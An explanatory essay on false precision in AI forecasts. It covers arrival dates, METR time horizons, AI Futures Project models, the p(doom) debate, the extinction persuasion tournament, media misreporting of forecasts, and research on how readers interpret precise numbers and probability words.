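# False Precision in AI Forecasts: How to State, Show and Read Uncertain Numbers

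## What a quantitative AI forecast contains and what its readers see

A quantitative AI forecast is a claim about the future of artificial intelligence that includes a number, such as a date, a growth rate, a probability or a sum of money. False precision means stating that number more exactly than the evidence allows. An obvious example would be naming the exact day of an event that could come at any point in the next thirty years, but such obvious cases are rare. More often, a forecaster starts with a wide range of possibilities, and other people narrow it before it reaches a newspaper headline.

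Arrival dates, which attract the most attention, give the year in which AI will first manage some defined thing, such as all of a company's programming. Other forecasts extend a capability trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, extrapolated its own trend and got 2030 as the date when AI can do month-long software tasks half the time. A catastrophe probability, nicknamed p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Other forecasts are economic, such as one in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a post from the group that wrote the scenario AI 2027. Frontier AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year, and at that pace it would reach $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031. The group grants that this extrapolation is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing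 technology sector levelled off.

Some readers of AI forecasts have decisions to make. US vice-president JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 in an interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian retelling of a Guardian story. A partner at a European venture fund commented under the AI Futures Project's post that well-educated friends gave up on such material because of the acronyms. People planning careers also read forecasts, and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours carried a 2025 article by Benjamin Todd on whether AI would match people at nearly everything by 2030. Most other readers depend on journalists to report what the forecasts say.

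### The statistical terms, on an invented example

Suppose a forecaster in late 2026 wants to predict when a robot will first install a kitchen in any ordinary house without help. She divides 100 percentage points among the possible dates.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 14% | 42% |
| 2030 | 10% | 52% |
| 2031–2035 | 22% | 74% |
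| 2036–2050 | 16% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | 100% |

The whole table is her forecast distribution, which lists every possible outcome with the probability she gives it. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the running total gives quantiles directly. Her 10% quantile is the end of 2027 and her 90% quantile is the end of 2050. The median is the 50% quantile, the date by which she thinks the robot is as likely as not to have arrived. Hers is late in 2030, when the running total passes 50%. The mode is the most likely value, which here is 2028, though she gives it only an 18% chance. If asked for a single year, she could answer 2028 (the mode) or 2030 (the median) based on the same forecast.

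The forecaster gives an 80% probability to the range between her 10% and 90% quantiles, which is called an 80% credible interval. A confidence interval looks the same on the page, but a statistician computes it from data, using a method that would cover the true value in a stated share of repetitions, often 95%. The robot she is forecasting will arrive at most once, so a range around its arrival date expresses somebody's belief.

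The table may also be a conditional forecast, for example one that assumes governments do not ban the machines. If she puts the chance of a ban at 25%, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 under a ban at 4%, her overall chance for 2030 is 0.75 × 52% + 0.25 × 4%, or 40%. Anyone who quotes her 52% without the condition overstates her overall forecast by 12 percentage points.

She could have written the table from judgment alone or used a Monte Carlo model. Such a model uses a formula that turns inputs, such as the price of robot arms or the yearly fall in error rates, into an arrival date. She gives each input a range, and a computer draws a random value from each range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that give a date in 2028 becomes the probability of arrival in 2028.

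### Precision, accuracy and calibration

Precision is how finely someone states a number, and accuracy is how close that number is to the outcome. If the forecaster had predicted that the robot would fit its first kitchen on 17 October 2030, and it had done so, her forecast would have been perfectly accurate but still falsely precise. She would have been right by luck, because she had no evidence for choosing that day over the day before, or even over a day in 2033.

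Forecasts are well calibrated when events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Checking this takes a long run of forecasts, and no single arrival date can settle it. There is reason to doubt forecasters' calibration even before such a check, because research reviewed in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) found people's probability judgments poorly calibrated and overconfident. Teigen notes that even unbiased numbers can look more scientific than they deserve. He also describes the "congruence principle" of the psychologists Budescu and Wallsten, which says that the precision of an estimate should reflect how uncertain the outcome is.

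Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is weaker evidence about calibration than it looks, because misses on several AI questions may all result from misjudging one rate of progress. A miss alone also doesn't show whether a forecaster stated a number too precisely.

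### The milestones and the time horizon

An arrival date needs a defined thing to arrive. "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, is too loose for the purpose, and the AI Futures Project mostly uses narrower milestones:

- **Automated coder (AC).** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, place it at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
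- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** At roughly this point, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** Such a system is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definitions in the AI Futures Project's model are stricter and more unusual. An automated coder may use only 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR must also match the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. A TED-AI must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The group's November 2026 post describes TED-AI as AI that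 can automate all white-collar work, which is not quite the same claim.

Much of the evidence on coding comes from METR's 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives an AI system the same tasks and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve in which the system's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The paper found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

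A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone, as readers often assume. The AI is typically several times faster when it succeeds. It also doesn't have an even chance of succeeding on every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

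### One forecast, from inputs to headline

Eli Lifland's forecast for the automated coder, from the end of December 2025, is a useful example because he published the intermediate steps, though it is now out of date.

METR had measured some of the forecast's inputs, chiefly the time horizons of existing systems, though it acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no timed human attempts behind them. Lifland and his colleagues supplied many of the others and called them "intuitive guesses". One guess was the time horizon an automated coder would need. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leans towards earlier dates than Lifland, cut his median for that horizon from three years to one (at 80% reliability) in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought it unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.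 The simulation treats guesses and measurements alike as ranges, so readers can't tell from the finished curve which inputs were guessed.

The model extended METR's trend, then adjusted it down for any slowdown in the growth of computing power and staff and up for any AI help with AI research. Monte Carlo runs turned this into a distribution. The distribution didn't reflect factors missing from the formula, which had no separate treatment of shortages in training data.

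Model builders sometimes skip the simulation runs, set every input to its median and report the single resulting date. That date can differ from the median of the runs. Suppose a milestone needs two independent pieces of work, each with an even chance of being finished within four years. Setting both to their medians gives four years, but the chance that both are finished by then is 25%, so the median for the milestone is later than four years.

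Lifland then adjusted the forecast for what he thought the model had missed. He moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90% quantile from 2062 to 2085. His all-things-considered forecast, meaning what he actually believed, had a 10% quantile of mid-2027. For TED-AI he adjusted in the other direction, and his own median in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* is about a year and a half earlier than the model's. Because his adjustments went in both directions, a reader who has only the model output cannot correct it by rule of thumb.

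Summarizing the forecast as the single figure "mid-2032" leaves out a range of more than 57 years, which extends five years before the median and more than fifty years after it.

A chart can show the whole distribution, and the group's website has charts that do. The group also graphed how Lifland's and Kokotajlo's median dates for AGI changed over time, with each forecast shown as a single point. Where the record gave only "2030", Lifland generally plotted 2030.5. Kokotajlo's 2018 median is plotted as 2070. Lifland estimated it from a 30% probability by 2040, commenting "maybe means something like 2070 median?", but the graph doesn't show that uncertainty.

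In January 2026, the Guardian and other outlets reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his dates. The AI Futures Project objected that the outlets had compared its old most likely year with the new model's date under median inputs. It said they had also mistaken the website's default result, which used Lifland's inputs, for Kokotajlo's view. Antena 3 reported the new forecast for superintelligence as a single year, 2034.

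By April 2026, Lifland's median for the automated coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR (2026) had expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and the new set gave a faster trend. By November, he and his co-authors all expected the SAR, a harder milestone than the automated coder, to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. The title of their post hedges its 2027 "intelligence explosion" with "looks like" but omits the condition about a slowdown.

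### Three sources of uncertainty

Random error is the easiest to deal with. If the kitchen-robot forecaster runs her simulation 100 times and 52 runs end by 2030, another 100 runs could easily give 47 or 57. The standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs would reduce it to half a point. The same error arises when METR tests a system on a limited set of tasks, since a different set would give a somewhat different horizon.

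Running a Monte Carlo model more times does not reduce the uncertainty in its inputs. One input in the AI Futures Project's model sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. There is little data on this input, and METR points out that it can move the forecast date of the first automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The model's result can reflect this uncertainty if the forecaster gives the input a wide enough range.

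Doubt about the model itself is harder to put into a range, because it concerns whether the formula is right. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model, and the median date for full coding automation moved three to five years later. Changes to the model accounted for more of this shift than new evidence did. The old version had two faults that wider input ranges would not have exposed. It did not properly account for diminishing returns to software research, and it had a bug in how it estimated AI's help with that research.

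The next large miss was in the opposite direction. In August 2026, even the group's most aggressive model-based distribution gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by 1.7 times or more by November. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from a METR report that this had happened. They treated the surprise as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the fault, although events given a 4% chance by a sound model still happen one time in 25, and the 1.7 is itself an estimate. Their reading seems right, given the size of the previous correction.

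Published intervals usually cover random error, sometimes uncertain inputs, and seldom error in the model behind the estimate. METR computes the error bars on its time horizons, such as the wide ones around Claude Opus 4.5, by resampling its tasks. These error bars don't account for the choice of convention for human completion times, which METR thinks could shift results by a factor of more than 1.25. They also didn't account for a mistake in the curve-fitting. METR (2026) reported that correcting it lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%.

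METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is unusual in offering two ranges. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR judged that the underlying pace of progress had about doubled, but that the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It chose this wider range because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and because growth in the comparison years may have been unusually slow. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives both ranges in its text but only "al doble" (double) in its headline.

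## Whether to give a number at all

A forecaster can give an estimate as a number, in words such as "likely", or both, or can decline to estimate. Most of the argument about this choice concerns p(doom), the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The term goes back to 2009 and a programmer in Boston, according to *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* in L'Express. It became widely known in September 2026. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) singles out a post on X by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Harford asks what a sensible estimate of that chance would look like.

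### The case against numbers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to using such estimates in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a state owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, and that if one of those reasons is a probability, someone has to be able to explain where it came from. They don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise, or to companies using the results.

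Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways for a forecaster to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar events in the past. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of comparable drivers, called a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgment, and for car insurance the choice might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps anyone judge whether a company will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

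Another way is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and they extrapolate from the relation between energy and frequency to estimate how often a very large one should occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. No comparable theory connects AI progress to extinction. Some forecasters have used guesses about the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need, but those guesses are much less reliable than the asteroid data and don't help estimate the risk of losing control of AGI.

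That leaves personal judgment, which other people might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no realistic record could earn this trust. In their supporting calculation, two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F does better only on the 1% of questions where the true probability is under 1%, and only slightly better there. If G's floor is ε, G's average score is worse by roughly ε² under the logarithmic rule, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and by roughly ε³ under the Brier rule, which uses squared errors. Individual scores vary far more than this by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. The number of questions needed to detect the gap therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic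 rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier rule. With ε at 0.01, those are around a hundred million and a trillion questions.

The calculation is less damaging than it looks, because it assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, they would tie on 99% of them and most of the luck would cancel out. Roughly 100,000 questions would then be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. An institute could run a test of that size, but the test couldn't include extinction, so the objection about track records depends mostly on the lack of a reference class.

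Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in parts of the AI safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Field, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with safety arguments were also the least worried. Learning the arguments could make people worry, or people who already worry could be more likely to learn them. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. This may be a fair rule for legislators, but it makes their essay a poor guide to whether the guesses are too high or too low.

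Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to what happens to a number after an expert gives it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. In their view, an expert turns a vague fear into a number, and an official turns the number back into a vague feeling that now has unearned authority.

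When AI as Normal Technology reposted the essay in October 2026, Narayanan and his coauthor added a preface. They said that quantifying forecasts is generally good, and that Narayanan advises a Forecasting Research Institute panel that collects expert forecasts about AI. They object only to estimates of existential risk, because no validated model or method produces them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the simpler objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 is hard to falsify. Human survival wouldn't refute it, because the forecast gives survival a 90% chance, and after extinction nobody would be left to check.

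### Why officials want figures anyway

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to figures when they face distrust from outsiders, because a figure worked out by fixed rules doesn't seem to depend on who worked it out. That would explain why a weak number can beat a good verbal argument. In one of his cases, the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours, made its cost-benefit analysis more and more formal while rival agencies, railways and power companies fought its projects. French state engineers were more secure and kept more room for their own judgment.

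The Corps had rules for its calculations, and its opponents could check the arithmetic. Nobody can check Hubinger's 10% in this way, but people who have learned to trust calculations like the Corps's may trust p(doom) just as much.

The economist Charles Manski has a slightly different complaint. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that depend on assumptions few people would believe. He often cites the Congressional Budget Office's March 2010 prediction that health-care reform would reduce US federal deficits by $138 billion by 2019. The office gave no range, although the result depended on how millions of patients, employers and insurers would behave. Manski also describes "dueling certitudes", where analysts with incompatible assumptions each publish an exact answer. TechRadar's 2024 article *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* contains an extreme case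 from AI. It compares the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999% chance of doom with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's figure of less than 0.01%.

Manski wants analysts to keep giving numbers but weaken their claims until the evidence can support them, usually by giving a range and listing the assumptions behind it.

### How people read probability words

Forecasters can use words instead of numbers, but people can mean very different probabilities by the same phrase. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues had all agreed on the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent later proposed a table of phrases, each with a range of probabilities.

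Later tests also found that people interpret the same probability phrases differently. Molly Hickman, of the forecasting site Metaculus, reproduces one in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In that test, the CIA analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what various phrases meant, and their answers varied widely. In the research that Teigen reviews, people translated "not certain" into anything from 5% to 70%, and most people don't realize how much others' interpretations differ from their own.

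Official scales haven't settled what probability words mean. According to Teigen, "likely" covers 66–100% for the UN's climate panel, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60–90% for NATO. Researchers who test such scales often find large gaps between the intended meanings and what readers understand.

Words for risk are especially confusing. One official scale for medical risks calls anything above 1% "high", but students and even doctors take "high risk" to mean about 40–50% and "low risk" to mean 5–10%. So a 10% chance of extinction is very high on the official scale but low in ordinary speech. This may be why Khan considered 15% optimistic.

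Describing a probability in words also pushes readers towards a decision. In an experiment by Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants advised a patient about a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone recommended it after reading that there was "some possibility" it would help. Only a third did after reading that this was "quite uncertain", even though people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30–35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment. A forecaster who leaves out the number to seem modest may therefore influence readers' decisions more.

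AI forecasters ran into the same problem in November 2026. Mother Jones quoted Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The phrase avoids false precision, but he could have meant 5% or 40%, so nobody will be able to score his forecast in May 2027.

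If a forecaster won't give a number, someone else may supply one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects percentages, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his p(doom) as almost 100%.

### The congruence principle

Budescu and Wallsten's congruence principle is a compromise that lets a forecaster use an exact number where the evidence supports one and a vaguer expression where it doesn't.

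The principle ties precision to uncertainty, which makes sense only if "uncertainty" refers to how well someone knows the probability. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but the probability of heads is known, so "50%" is right. For an election with a few good polls, "about 60%" might be right. For extinction by AI, an honest forecaster might have to say "somewhere between 0.1% and 20%".

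A numeric range lets a forecaster be vague without using words that readers will interpret in their own ways. She can also add a word to the range, as in "unlikely (5–20%)". Teigen reports that several researchers recommend such combinations because readers understand them better than either part alone. He also reports that speakers prefer to give words while listeners prefer to get numbers, though listeners care less about getting a number when the probability is poorly known.

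### The case for subjective probabilities

In her reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman goes further than the congruence principle and says she thinks probabilities are useful even for events with no reference class. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor make forecasts too. They wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. They also recommended policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates", and she asks what range. A commenter on the original essay similarly asked how anyone can be confident that restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it.

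A decision can imply an estimate that nobody has stated. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. If it cares only about money, it is acting as if that chance is below 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% risk of losing $1 trillion is worth $1 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments also care about whether a policy is legitimate, and that a refusal on those grounds implies no particular probability. That answer works for a ban on open models, but less well for a research budget.

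Hickman also values numbers because they show how opinion changes. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast was 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility" and Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The forecasts were more useful than this coverage. But wars are common enough to have a reference class, so the example is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

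Another of her examples supports her case by accident. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at about one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. Multiplying the two puts the chance of extinction at one in 100,000 at least, ten times the sceptic's original estimate, so the three numbers can't all be right. If the sceptic had called everything "very unlikely", nobody could have found the contradiction.

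Narayanan and Kapoor say that they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and that their complaint is about the evidence behind p(doom) estimates. The podcast Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability is a degree of belief, but this doesn't address their complaint.

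### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast alone and in teams, argued with each other, and could win money for persuading others. Because some outcomes won't be known until 2100, too late to pay the winners, the organizers scored long-range answers partly by how well participants predicted each other's forecasts.

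Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, quote these results for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

The quartiles describe disagreement between people. A quarter of the AI experts answered above 12%, but the table doesn't show how unsure each of them was. The answer at the experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the answer at the superforecasters' lower quartile. Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains that the two groups were supposed to pool their strengths and converge, but they didn't. The institute's own report says few people changed their minds.

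Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it. Hickman, who used to work at the institute, agrees that much of the disagreement came from different worldviews. She doesn't think this discredits the numbers, which can still show how opinion shifts if someone repeats the exercise.

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

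The same report gives little reason to conclude that the superforecasters also underestimate the risk of extinction. Over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture. People's short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-range risk.

This is a problem for Hickman, who had hoped that forecasts of AI progress would show whose view of the risk to trust. So far the evidence favors Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, though the test had only 38 questions and only some were about AI. More questions are due to be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

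The most worrying result came from the institute's separate survey of the public. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when it asked for odds. The odds version also gave examples of very rare events, so the format may not explain the whole difference. In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers wondered whether experts' estimates were also a product of the percentage scale. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible to this effect, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already formed a view.

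That seems plausible, but it is a guess. The result suggests that members of the public had no settled belief to measure. When a poll reports the average citizen's estimate of the chance of extinction, the figure mostly reflects how the question was asked.

### P(doom) in 2026

People who quote p(doom) figures often compare them as if they were estimates of one thing. The figures in circulation during 2026 had different events and deadlines attached:

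| Who | Figure | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
| Alex Turner | About one in three | Extinction or catastrophic derailment of civilization | Ten years, in one report |
| AI systems that make forecasts | Under 5% | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 |
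| Metaculus users | 5% | Human extinction or near-extinction | 2100 |

Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *The Economics of p(doom)* lists his estimate as about 50%, while TechRadar reported it in 2024 as 10% within 20 years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him to support an argument about avoiding extinction, a narrower event than the one he described.

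Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told a conference that his figure was an intuitive assessment from his experience in AI safety and not the result of a formal model, according to NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026). Headlines from the same media group left out this caveat. NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years* also changed the derailment of civilization into the death of everyone. For NDTV's *चैटबॉट नहीं, ये AI हैं इंसानों के लिए खतरा* (2026), the group's Hindi site ran a headline saying that AI could wipe out 33% of the population.

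News outlets also misreported Hubinger's forecast. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the deadline by about six years. L'Express attributes the 10% to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned. People can easily remember and repeat a number without the event it refers to, and p(doom) is more prone to this than most forecasts because its name doesn't define the event.

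Some figures also leave out a condition. Turner said the outcome "depends on what we do next", so his one in three seems to apply only if companies carry on as they are. Another forecaster might say 2% because she expects governments to step in, and a minister who cites her figure as a reason not to step in has misread it. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that this can't be fixed for AI. The commenter's reason was that one can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody acts, but making an AI system do what its owner wants is part of ordinary product development, so there is no natural "nobody acts" case to estimate.

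Harford suggests that people make many forecasts as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, rather than to see the future. He wonders whether exchanging p(doom) figures has become a ritual that replaces serious conversation about regulation. This seems a little unfair to Hubinger, whose "more than 10%" was a very effective way to tell the public that a safety researcher inside Anthropic is seriously alarmed. It didn't need a method behind it for that purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that words can convey alarm too. They praise the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, though they reject its claim, for stating bluntly and without a number that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority.

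Such a figure causes more trouble when someone puts it into a calculation. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes its inputs as "rough numerical guesses" and builds scenarios to match them. One scenario, "Nothing Ever Changes", reproduces the superforecasters' 0.38%. That figure is the median of guesses made in 2022, and it is now a parameter in an economic model, still given to two decimal places.

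### Which forecasts each argument reaches

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't apply to forecasts of time horizons or company revenue, which are based on years of data and can be checked within months. The AI Futures Project could recognize its mistake in November 2026 only because it had published a probability below 4% in August. If it had written "unlikely", it could have carried on as before. Manski's criticism that the number needs a range is the useful one for these forecasts.

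Arrival dates are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones as long as the milestone is clear, but a clear definition can make the forecast less useful. In 2024, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the 96% because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science, but they thought this definition made the forecast nearly useless for policy. A more relevant milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would keep even if it had to lay off its programmers instead. However, nobody outside the company may be able to tell exactly when it reaches that point. A number still makes sense for such a date if it comes with a wide range and a precise definition.

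Numbers can be useful for smaller disasters too. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who first studied superforecasters, in which AI systems forecast harms that start at a billion pounds or a thousand deaths. If such events happen, researchers can count them and slowly build a reference class. The project's estimates for the largest disasters will still depend on extrapolating from small harms to enormous ones. Asteroid researchers can justify that step with physics, but AI forecasters so far have nothing similar.

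Even for extinction, where the case against numbers is strongest, it is better to use rougher numbers and name the event, the deadline and any conditions. A risk analyst whom Gary Marcus quoted in his newsletter argues that p(doom) matters only in relation to a specific decision, which suggests a way to use figures that nobody fully trusts. Suppose a licensing rule for large AI training runs would be justified if the chance of extinction were above 0.1%. The median expert in 2022, at 3%, and the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would both support it, so their disagreement wouldn't matter. If the threshold were 1%, they would disagree about the rule, and a minister would have to examine their reasons, because neither has a forecasting record that could settle the question.

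## How many digits to state

A forecaster who gives a number has to choose how precisely to state it. She can put the chance of an event at 30%, 31% or 31.4%, and she can say she expects a machine in two years or in 104 weeks. People usually take the more precise figure as a sign that the speaker knows more, even when both figures mean the same thing.

Readers have some reason to take extra digits as a sign of accuracy and confidence. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, answers with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and the people who gave them tended to be more confident. Speakers also use round numbers as approximations. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone can say "100" when 103 people came, but can't say "103" when 100 came. Linguists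 call the range of values a number can stand for its pragmatic halo, and unround numbers have almost none. Readers may therefore give a forecaster some leeway if her median date is 2030 that they wouldn't give if it were 2031, even though she is equally unsure of both years.

### What readers infer from extra digits

Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014) tested whether people treat precision as a cue to confidence. In one of their two experiments, described in InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* (2013), 187 undergraduates read ten questions with answers and judged how confident the person giving each answer had been. Some answers were precise ("2,611 miles") and others were round ("2,600 miles"). The students thought that people who used more significant digits were more confident.

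In the other experiment, 163 paid participants guessed prices in a game like the television show The Price Is Right. They saw suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63, and chose who would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise estimates. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* notes that digits affect how confident an adviser seems, which is unrelated to real expertise, and that a charlatan could exploit this. Oppenheimer warned that a more specific claim is easier to get wrong, and that people may become more sceptical of someone who was confidently wrong.

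The unit matters as well as the digits. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, told each of 90 students that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks". The students circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. On average, the two dates were 140 days apart for "1 year", 105 days for "12 months" and 84 days for "52 weeks". In a similar test about a car repair, the gap was about 25 days for "1 month" and about 20 days for "30 days" or "31 days".

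Such wording can also change what people do. Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to rent one of two GPS devices for a 90-minute hike over difficult ground. When the descriptions gave battery life in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, which lasted "up to 120 minutes". Only 26% chose it when the descriptions used hours and listed its battery life as "up to 2 hours".

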